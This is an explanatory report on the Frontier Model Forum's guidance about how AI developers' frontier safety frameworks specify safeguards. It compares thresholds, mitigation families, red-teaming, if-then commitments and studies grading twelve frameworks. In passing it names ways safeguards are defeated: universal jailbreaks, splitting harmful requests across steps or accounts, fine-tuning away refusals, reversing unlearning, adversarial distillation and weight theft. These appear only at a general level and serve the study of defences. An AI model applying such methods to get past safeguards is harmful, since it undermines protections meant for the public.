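# Frontier Model Forum guidance on how safety frameworks should specify safeguards

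## The Frontier Model Forum and frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its most advanced ("frontier") models. These risks are on the scale of a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. The framework's central commitment is that if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the developer will take protective steps before releasing the model or training it further.

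Since 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by leading developers, has published guidance on how to write these frameworks. Some of it covers safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk a model poses. The Forum mostly calls them "mitigations". For example, a company can train a model to refuse certain requests, screen its traffic for misuse with a second model (a classifier), limit who gets access, or protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

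### The Forum and the standing of its papers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. According to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*, they announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The membership was the same in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director named only those six firms in testimony to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

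The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is funded by member fees, overseen by representatives of its members, and does not lobby. It is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each member firm has one seat on the board, and most board members work on policy or governance, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

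The Forum's papers are not binding. The Forum described its first outline of a framework, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, as "a preliminary consensus among member firms", and added that other approaches might also satisfy the international commitments behind it. Because the Forum based this outline partly on frameworks its members had already published, agreement between a member's framework and the Forum's guidance is weak evidence that either is right.

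To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, and must show that it has review processes that could delay or suspend a release, according to the Forum's *Membership*. These admission criteria fall well short of requiring members to follow the Forum's papers.

Half of the members may want something firmer. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that these three companies hope to launch a separate self-regulatory body by early 2027, modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. It would reportedly set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers it would have.

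### Where the frameworks came from

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces the idea to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR published a primer on such policies. Many developers already had policies for everyday harms. The frameworks add a layer of scrutiny for risks that share four features:

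- The model adds risk beyond what search engines and other existing tools already make possible. This is its marginal risk.
- The harm would be severe and widespread, with many victims or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- A credible path leads from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- The harm could come too fast for anyone to respond, or be impossible to undo.

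A company cannot wait for the first catastrophe before tightening its rules, so its framework has to set rules for abilities that no model has yet shown. Every Forum member's framework covers at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system that takes over the work of AI research.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including all six of the Forum's present members, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. By April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed twelve published frameworks. Ten came from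 the original sixteen signatories, so by the Forum's count the other six had missed the deadline.

The companies promised to specify their thresholds, but for safeguards they promised only to describe a method. They agreed to state the points at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they had chosen those points, and to give specific examples. Under the text, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. For safeguards, they agreed to "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented". A company could meet the literal wording of that commitment without naming any safeguards in advance.

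The signatories also promised to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that its residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They may change their approach as the science develops, but must explain the change publicly.

### One threshold for the model, another for its release

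In the Seoul text, "threshold" means both the point at which a model without safeguards would be too dangerous and the level below which risk must stay once safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum separated these two meanings in its June 2025 report.

A *capability threshold* (the Forum's full term is "enabling capability threshold") is an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company deployed the model without additional safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where it could help someone develop a biological weapon. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company should examine the model more closely and may need stronger safeguards, though harm will not necessarily follow.

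An *acceptable deployment threshold* applies to the same model with its safeguards in place. The company uses it to decide whether it can release the model, or continue training it, at a tolerable level of risk. That depends on the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work, how well society could absorb an attack, and how the model is released. Meta rates the risk separately for closed deployment, limited release and open release of the weights, so a model could be acceptable for closed deployment but not for open release.

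The Forum defends this sequence by arguing that a concrete trigger keeps a company from spending on safeguards too early and from putting them off once a model is getting close to a dangerous ability. The Forum kept the same basic structure in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold that a framework could use as a trigger: the computing power used in training, an estimated level of risk, a specific capability, and an outcome that the model could help bring about. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms can make a small model dangerous. A risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability of mass deaths, would measure danger directly, but nobody can estimate such numbers reliably. Aviation regulators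 can set a tolerable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have a long record of flights and failures, and AI has no such record. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as "an effective compromise", and thinks outcome thresholds may prove to be another.

At both stages, a company faces the problem of deciding what to compare the risk with. It can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. This is consistent, but it could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals release similar models with weaker protection. Alternatively, the company can count only the risk its own model adds to that of the tools available at the time. This could lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which the total risk grows because successive models each add a little, but none adds enough to cross a threshold.

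The Forum leaves this question open, and in mid-2025 its members handled it differently. OpenAI's framework, for example, let it adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer had released a comparable system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI confirmed that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announced the change publicly, and stayed more protective than the other developer. Under such a clause, a company's response to reaching a threshold depends partly on what its competitors have done.

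### A worked example: help for non-experts in biology

The members come closest to agreement on biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all six frameworks use slight variations of one core test, which is whether the model can significantly help people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The frameworks' wording as of May 2025 differs more than "slight variations" suggests.

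| Company | Who receives the help | What the help achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Significant assistance in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event |
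| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Success at complex chemical and biological workflows |
| Microsoft ("critical" level) | A low-skilled actor | Significantly lower barriers to developing and delivering a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance in creating known biological or chemical threats |

The baselines also differ. Anthropic compared the model's help with what was online in 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever research and tools are publicly available. In principle, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

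A single test cannot show whether a new model has reached this threshold, so the developer gathers several kinds of evidence. Benchmarks measure the model's knowledge, biosafety experts probe it for dangerous ideas, and uplift studies measure how much better people do at relevant tasks with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on the known bottlenecks, including obtaining materials, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and releasing the agent.

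The developer must then decide whether the improvement is "significant", but the guidance doesn't say how. The Forum concedes that the word is ambiguous, that companies have to use their own judgment, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. Developers therefore have considerable discretion in deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

When a developer concludes that its model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum says this should mainly inform decisions about further risk assessment or safeguards, because good advice from a model does not supply a laboratory or dangerous materials. The biosafety brief does not specify which safeguards to use. The Forum covers them in other papers, chiefly its report *Frontier Mitigations*.

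### Three ways to finish the sentence

The developer's framework therefore contains a sentence that begins "If a model can give non-experts significant help with a biological weapon, then ...", and somebody has to write the rest. There are roughly three ways to do it. (The division is an aid for the reader; the Forum does not sort frameworks this way.)

- **Name the measures.** "... then we will block requests for help with dangerous pathogens by means of a classifier, give only vetted researchers access to the unblocked model, and store the weights under the following security controls."
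- **Set a standard.** "... then we will release it only with safeguards that stop a malicious non-expert from reliably getting that help." The company remains free to choose the means.
- **Name only the process.** "... then our safety committee will review the evidence and decide which safeguards are adequate before any release."

Real frameworks mix these approaches, and the distinctions between them are not always clear. Amazon's test in the June 2025 report is recognisably a standard, since it requires safeguards to "appropriately mitigate the risks", for example by preventing malicious actors from reliably eliciting the capability. OpenAI asked whether "safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk". This is worded as a standard, but until someone defines how much is sufficient, it works more like a process, because whoever makes the decision also decides what the test requires.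 Anthropic combined a default set of required safeguards with an assessment of whether they were sufficient. The Seoul wording on safeguards can be met with a process alone.

How a framework specifies safeguards determines what outsiders can hold a company to. If the framework promises a classifier, an auditor can check that it is running, but it may still fail against a new method of attack. A standard directly addresses whether the protection works, but somebody has to design a test for it, and the company and its critics may disagree about what counts as "reliably". If the framework only describes a process, the public can learn afterwards that a committee met, but cannot know beforehand what the committee will require.

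In its February 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued for setting risk thresholds early because severe risks may take significant resources and lead time to address, and because without predefined thresholds decisions about safety measures "may become more ad hoc". Both reasons seem to apply to safeguards as well, since a company that waits for the dangerous model before choosing them may lack the time to build them and be reluctant to pay for expensive ones. But a company that chooses years ahead has to guess at a model it has not built and at attacks nobody has tried. How much about its safeguards, if anything, should a company decide in advance?

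## What the Forum asks companies to say about safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum gave its most direct answer in November 2024, in its first outline of a framework, where it wrote that companies should "describe the mitigation measures they plan to apply at each threshold" to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Its examples are security measures to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, and safety measures against misuse once the model is on the market. Taken alone, this sentence means that companies should name the measures for each threshold. The opening of the outline supports that reading, because the Forum says there that frameworks help by specifying thresholds, evaluations and "mitigation strategies" before a company develops the models in question.

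However, the Forum asks companies to do this only "to the extent possible while maintaining the effectiveness and integrity of such measures". This most naturally means that a company may withhold details that would help someone defeat a safeguard, such as the design of a classifier. That exception is fairly narrow. It doesn't obviously cover a company that hasn't chosen any safeguards yet, since that company has no details to protect. But "to the extent possible" might be broad enough to excuse it anyway, and the Forum does not ask companies to disclose that they have left something out.

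### "Should", "may" and the fallback

The Forum's choice of verbs in the outline shows which parts of a framework it treats as essential.

| Part of the framework | Verb | What the company would write |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Should | Clear capability or risk thresholds, and the reasons for choosing them |
| Safeguards | Should, to the extent possible | The measures it plans to apply at each threshold |
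| Monitoring | Should | A process for checking, continually, whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Test of success | May | Criteria for deciding that a model is safe enough for further training or release |
| Internal compliance | May | Commitments that keep the company to its own framework |

Surprisingly, a company could follow the Forum's outline, state when a model becomes dangerous and list its safeguards without explaining how it will tell whether they have worked. Elsewhere, the outline suggests that companies might publish a report confirming that a safeguard has brought a model up to "the predefined standard for safety", which someone would first have to write.

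The outline also includes a fallback commitment for when a model passes a threshold and the company has no effective safeguards for it. The company commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has them. According to the Forum, every framework existing at the time included this commitment. It makes an incomplete list of safeguards easier to accept, because a company that planned badly would have to stop or at least slow down.

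It is less clear how much the fallback requires. In the main text, the Forum mentions restricting development *and* public deployment, but in its summary table it asks for a commitment to pause development *or* public deployment. Under the second wording, a company could keep training the model and only delay its release. Both versions mention only public deployment, so neither addresses the company's internal use of the model. The fallback applies when "effective" safeguards are missing, but companies "may" leave out the criteria for judging effectiveness.

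In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that under its members' frameworks, development or deployment "may be paused until sufficient mitigations are in place". It was describing existing documents, not giving new advice, so the statement neither cancels nor strengthens the earlier commitment.

### Five families of safeguards

The Forum had promised to explore the parts of a framework in more depth. For safeguards it did so in June 2025, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which sorts them into five families. The Forum is candid about the weaknesses of each. (Fine-tuning, which comes up repeatedly, means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.)

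| Family | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Filtering dangerous material out of the training data; making a trained model "unlearn" it | Users can put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the model or by including it in a prompt |
| Behavioural alignment | Training the model to refuse harmful requests | The dangerous abilities remain underneath, and a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the training |
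| Detection and intervention | Classifiers that screen requests and answers; human review of flagged cases | Attackers can split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts |
| Access control | Identity checks; staged release; running the model in a closed environment | Strict checks burden legitimate researchers and raise privacy concerns |
| Ecosystem support | Sharing information about threats; supporting better screening of DNA orders | Other organisations usually run these defences, and too much detail gives attackers a roadmap |

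Data filtering shows why no single family of safeguards is enough. Knowledge about pathogens helps people develop vaccines as well as weapons, so removing all of it would make the model far less useful for medicine. Removing only the most dangerous material may not work, because a model can combine harmless facts into a dangerous ability. The Forum reports that developers rely more heavily on safeguards applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably. Its most encouraging example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, generated artificial training examples from them, and trained classifiers on those examples. The classifiers withstood thousands of hours of testing by people looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the model's protections across many requests.

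The Forum describes these as measures its members use or are researching. It adds that "Other equally valid approaches exist" and that some of the listed measures will not suit a given model. Developers choose measures based on how they release the model, who might attack it, what is technically feasible, what they can afford and their target level of residual risk.

The Forum does not connect any safeguard to a threshold in the report. For a model past a capability threshold, the Forum says only that developers "apply appropriate frontier mitigations" and check the result. If a company's model can help a novice produce a pathogen, the company cannot learn from the catalogue which measures the Forum thinks it needs, or how strong they should be.

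### Testing the safeguards

The Forum gives more definite advice about testing safeguards. A developer can test each one separately, for example by measuring what share of harmful requests a classifier catches and how many of its alarms are false. It can also test them together, since safeguards that work alone may fail in combination. Internal teams know the system well but share its builders' blind spots, so developers also bring in outside "red teams" to attack it, give selected researchers special access, and pay members of the public who find ways around the safeguards. Many developers give testers at least as much access as a real attacker would have, such as higher usage limits or even the model's weights, which makes the resulting risk estimate more likely to be too high than too low.

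Some developers and outside researchers have begun to use such results to estimate residual risk. They start with the risk the model would pose without safeguards and estimate how much of it the safeguards remove. This requires knowing how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, how many attackers there are, and how skilled and persistent they are. Red-teaming can measure the effort, but experts have to guess at the number of attackers and their skill and persistence.

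An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose experts expect 100 people a year to seek a model's help with a weapon, of whom 90 would give up within a day and 10 would keep trying for a month. If testers need about a week to break through, the safeguards stop the 90 but not the 10, and about a tenth of the original risk remains, or probably more, since the persistent attackers are likely to be the capable ones. If 30 people would persist, the residual risk triples. But if the company improves its safeguards so that a break-in takes two weeks, the estimate doesn't change. The Forum recommends checking which inputs matter most in this way, called sensitivity analysis, as one possible tool.

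A developer can then write up its claims, evidence and assumptions in something like a safety case, a structured argument that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. The Forum cites Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude 4, in which Anthropic explained the design, argued that the remaining risk was low enough, and listed the conditions it had to keep meeting for the safeguards to stay effective.

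A company could use these methods to set a fairly exact standard before it built a model. For example, it could promise that a red team with a certain level of skill would need at least a certain number of hours to get past the safeguards. The Forum does not propose a passing threshold for detection rate, length of red-teaming or residual risk.

### Biology, outside assessors and cyberattacks

In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025), the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that its members' frameworks list general safeguards but "do not specify how or which of these techniques are well suited" to biological risks. The taxonomy explains what each technique would do in biology, such as filtering out instructions for engineering pathogens or detecting a user who gathers the steps of a weapons programme through individually harmless questions.

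The Forum also marks how widely the members' frameworks mention each technique. Only refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs appear in all of them. Data filtering, custom-trained classifiers, abuse monitoring over time and staged release appear in some. The Forum still classes identity checks for users as experimental or proposed. Mentioning a technique in a framework does not commit a company to using it at a particular threshold. The Forum says that it does not intend the list to be prescriptive, and it makes no claim about the best combination of techniques. It instead advises companies to fit their safeguards to specific, plausible threats and then check that they work.

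The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes how outside assessors can check the developer's own tests, attack the safeguards with methods of their choosing, or contribute expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum lets the developer decide when any of this is worthwhile, and says that it is describing current practices "rather than prescribed standards", since no such standards exist yet. But it says that an assessor who reviews the whole argument for releasing a model needs to see the developer's acceptance criteria, which a framework "may" include under the 2024 outline. If the developer has never written these criteria down, the assessor can look for mistakes in its reasoning but has no agreed threshold for judging the results.

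The February 2026 report on cyberattacks was the Forum's best opportunity to link safeguards to thresholds, because it was the first in its series to apply frameworks to a single kind of risk. The Forum listed all six members' cyber thresholds in one table and safeguards in several others, but didn't connect the two. OpenAI's "high" threshold, for example, covers a model that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Readers can't tell from the report what OpenAI or any other company should do about such a model. The Forum says again that its list "is not prescriptive".

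However, the Forum's language on testing has become stronger. In June 2025 it called it "important" for developers to verify that their safeguards reduce risk to acceptable levels, and in July it called this "critical". By February 2026, it said developers "must verify" this. The Forum still hasn't defined "acceptable". It says that deciding how to balance risk and benefit in cybersecurity will require input from security experts, policymakers and others. That seems right, but in the meantime each company has to verify its safeguards against a level it chooses itself.

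### The case for flexibility

Neither of two Forum submissions to the US government contains an argument for or against specifying safeguards in advance, though both were natural places to defend the Forum's flexible approach. The first, in September 2024, commented on draft guidance about misuse from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency (Frontier Model Forum, 2024). The *FMF Response* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) was sent in March 2025 to the White House office preparing an AI Action Plan. In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole declined to advocate specific policies at all. The Forum's preference for flexibility must therefore be inferred from phrases such as "to the extent possible", "appropriate" and "not prescriptive". Its papers do give reasons that support the preference, mostly while explaining something else, and together these reasons make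 a strong case.

One reason not to commit firmly to particular safeguards is that the science is young. In its comment to NIST, the Forum called the science and measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature", and agreed with NIST that methods for evaluating safeguards are at an early stage. Best practices would have to change as knowledge improved. In *Frontier Mitigations* the Forum added that the field lacks reliable ways to tell how well behavioural training works, or whether it will keep working on more advanced models. A firm promise to use unlearning, for example, could have tied a company to a weak safeguard. The Forum's biology taxonomy says OpenAI's framework included "unlearning or data filtering" among its techniques, but also warns that people may be able to reverse unlearning with relatively modest effort.

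The Forum also notes, in both *Frontier Mitigations* and the cyber report, that safeguards can become less effective as attackers find new ways around them. In its paper on outside assessors, it warns that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release. A list of safeguards that was sound when published could be out of date within months.

Other developers can make a safeguard obsolete too. If one company protects its model and another releases an equally capable model with no protection, attackers will use the unprotected one. Meserole describes a quicker way to produce an unprotected model, called adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. The new model gains the abilities but not the safeguards. The biology taxonomy suggests that once such models are available, defences outside the model matter most,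 such as checks by firms that sell synthetic DNA.

The right safeguards also depend on how a company releases its model. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can screen every request, close accounts and update its classifiers, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately and fine-tune away its refusals. The Forum warns in its taxonomy that refusal training may be less robust for open-weight models, and also for hosted models that customers can fine-tune. One list of measures per capability threshold would therefore suit some releases badly. A company could instead write a separate list for each kind of release, though this would make the framework longer.

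Probably the strongest reason is that safeguards can substitute for one another. The Forum says in *Frontier Mitigations* that a model with better behavioural training might need fewer restrictions on access. The combined protection of all the layers is what matters, and it depends on whether they fail independently, a point the Forum makes in the taxonomy. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated. If the same attacks defeat both, they will still miss one in ten, and a company that kept a promise to use both would be no safer than with one.

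One safeguard can sometimes interfere with another. When a model refuses a malicious request, the attacker learns to try something else, and the misuse becomes harder to detect. The Forum therefore suggests in the taxonomy that developers may use monitoring and intervention instead of refusals, as well as alongside them. A framework that required refusals would rule out the first option. This is a good argument against naming individual measures years ahead, but a much weaker one against setting a standard for what the safeguards achieve together.

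Stricter safeguards also have drawbacks, and the Forum wants developers to be able to adjust them. A model that refuses too readily will turn away people with ordinary medical questions. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, and a classifier may need information about who is asking and what system they are working on. The Forum points out that strict vetting could also deny useful defensive tools to small organisations, which may lack the staff to meet the requirements.

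The last reason is secrecy, which the Forum built into its 2024 outline. It told NIST that too much transparency can "enable malicious actors to bypass protections". That warning was about publishing the details of evaluations, but the Forum's paper on outside assessors says much the same about safeguards, that detailed documentation could help people exploit them. A company can keep some details private and still decide on its safeguards early. The Forum advised NIST to release some test prompts and hide the rest, so that outsiders could check the work without learning all of it. A company could treat its safeguards the same way, by settling them in advance, showing the full plan to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement, and publishing a version without the details that an attacker could use.

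## The case for specifying safeguards in advance

The main argument for specifying safeguards in advance is that they take time to build, and a company with a finished model and a release date is in a poor position to decide how much protection is needed.

Holden Karnofsky set out the argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He had worked with METR in 2023 to define and promote the first policies of this kind. An if-then commitment is a company's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or development until they are.

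### Karnofsky's if-then commitment

Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The "if" part, which he calls a tripwire, is met when the model can give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines this person as having a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

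Under the "then" part, the company may deploy the model only if "a determined actor would reliably fail to elicit such advice", and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights.

Both conditions set a standard without requiring a particular safeguard, so the company can use refusal training, monitoring, removal of dangerous knowledge or some mixture. A red team, perhaps from outside the company, then tries to extract the dangerous advice and approves the safeguards only if its attempts fail. The Forum's strongest argument for flexibility, that one safeguard can substitute for another, doesn't count against a commitment like this one because the commitment allows such substitutions.

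Karnofsky expects several benefits from setting the commitment early. One political benefit is that people can support it without first agreeing on when the dangerous ability will arrive. Those who think the ability is imminent can support the commitment because they expect it to produce real safeguards soon, and those who think the ability is decades away can support it because they expect it to require little more than some testing.

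Specifying safeguards in advance also helps companies plan. A company that expects its models to reach the tripwire in three years can work backwards from that date to decide whom to hire and what to build. Anthropic reported that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own standard in time. A company that had promised only to choose appropriate safeguards later would probably struggle to plan this way. The commitment also gives the people who design capability tests a definite question to answer. And if companies can release powerful models only with strong protection, they have a reason to compete on protection.

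Not every early framework had a complete "then" part. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework described levels of security and deployment safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which level each capability required. The company said it intended to match levels to capabilities in a later version.

Karnofsky describes the work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping", and concedes that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also acknowledges that the commitments may not be ready if dangerous abilities arrive quickly. He doesn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, so he thinks regulation will eventually have to back them. In 2024, however, he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. He also thinks if-then commitments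 suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

He also accepts that the worst risks may be ones nobody has listed yet. His partial answer is that the same protection often works against different threats. Strong security for model weights is useful whether a thief wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, so a company can start on it without knowing which threat will come first. Preparing early is harder with misuse classifiers, because a company has to train them on particular kinds of request.

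Finally, less careful companies might overtake those that keep their commitments. Karnofsky suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a developer without such commitments were close to building a more capable model. METR has drafted wording that would require the company to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. An escape clause probably makes the commitment easier to adopt, but it ties a company's safeguards to its rivals' behaviour, much as OpenAI's clause about comparable systems does.

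### Putting numbers on both sides

Words like "reliably" and "highly unlikely" still leave room for argument. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) try to replace such words with measurements, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

This scheme starts with a *risk tolerance*, the highest acceptable probability of a given harm per year. The company then chooses two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator*, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill, measures danger. A *key control indicator*, such as the number of successful jailbreaks per month, measures how well the safeguards work. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. Once a model reaches the risk threshold, the company must meet the control threshold or pause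 development.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of a capability threshold paired with a safeguard. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the company must protect the model's weights to security level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The purpose is to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

The company must also use risk modelling to show that level 3 is enough. Campos and colleagues don't do this for their example, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose criminals could steal the weights and then use the model in an attack that does $500 million of damage. With ordinary security, experts estimate a 20% chance of theft each year and a 10% chance that the thieves then carry out the attack. The combined risk is 2% a year, twice the tolerance. If level 3 security cuts the chance of theft to 5%, the risk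 falls to 0.5%, and the company may proceed.

Now suppose the next model scores 80%, and the thieves' chance of success rises to 30%. With the same security, the risk is 1.5% a year. The company has to bring the chance of theft down to about 3%, stop, or admit that it is accepting more risk than it said it would. Campos and colleagues describe this as a three-way relationship, in which any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. (The example covers only theft. Customers could also misuse the model through the company's own service, which would need a second control indicator.)

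The scheme lets a company decide how much protection it needs before deciding how to provide it. It also makes the company's risk tolerance public. A company that never states a tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it settles for, but outsiders can't easily tell what it is. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, but in the meantime they ask companies to publish their own.

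The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to do most of the work on safeguards before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a team that works well ahead of release faces less commercial pressure to cut corners. A company can also use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, to predict which thresholds a planned model will cross.

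The weak point is the probabilities. In the invented example, if the first model gave thieves a 25% chance of success instead of 10%, level 3 security would leave a risk of 1.25% a year and fail the test. Campos and colleagues suggest getting such estimates from Delphi surveys, in which experts answer over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing what the others think. The experts might be asked which task a model would have to manage before it raised a criminal gang's odds of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points, but it isn't obvious that anyone knows the answer.

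Campos and colleagues mostly agree. They say that linking capabilities to risks in this way "remains challenging", and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. They admire the US aviation regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but the Forum seems to be right that nobody can yet estimate such numbers reliably for AI. A company could still adopt the pairs without such estimates. It could publish a measurable target for its safeguards, admit that the target is partly a guess, and explain any later change.

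### What twelve frameworks specify

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. These figures show only whether a framework includes each element, so a vague paragraph counts as much as a detailed plan.

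Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve documents for detail. They turned the scheme of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each one. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

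Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, and got 54%. (Their conclusion gives 51%, but 54% matches the average of their four equally weighted areas.)

| Area | Lowest and highest score | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
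| Identifying risks | 7% to 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% to 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 5% to 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% to 49% | 20% | 75% |

Companies scored low on treating risks partly because they often promised to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. Anthropic, for example, wrote of developing plans to audit its security programme, and Google DeepMind wrote of "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Cohere listed safeguards against misuse but didn't say which ones applied at each level of capability. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to them.

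Several companies were also less precise about more dangerous models. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, defined its misuse safeguards in detail for all but the highest of its four levels. Anthropic did so for its second safety level but gave mostly broad aims for its third. OpenAI detailed its security measures for models with "high" capability but not for "critical" ones. This may be because companies find it hard to plan for models they have never seen, but late planning would do the most damage with those models.

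Companies were more specific about security than about misuse. The best score for measures against theft was 74%, for Amazon, which named particular encryption standards, while the best score for measures against misuse was 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can copy established practice in cybersecurity, while nothing equivalent exists for preventing the misuse of AI models. If so, security is easier to specify in advance, and it is also the part that Karnofsky expects to be useful against threats nobody has foreseen.

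Some companies set standards in words. OpenAI scored 75% for describing what its misuse safeguards should achieve, including resistance to jailbreaks and detection of harmful use. But no company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none showed that its safeguards would meet the standard it had set.

### How much the scores prove

Stelling and colleagues wrote the rubric themselves, and two of them, Campos and Papadatos, were lead authors of the scheme behind it. SaferAI also helped G42 with its framework, which ranked third. More importantly, the rubric is based on the assumption that companies should specify safeguards in advance. The low scores therefore show how far companies are from that ideal, but they are not evidence that reaching it would make anyone safer.

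The study also covers only what companies have published. A company may have better safeguards than it describes, or may not follow its own documents. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. The combined score does not prove that a single company could do everything at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers, and such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

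Some of the scores are also out of date. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study and made them less specific in several places. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues graded.

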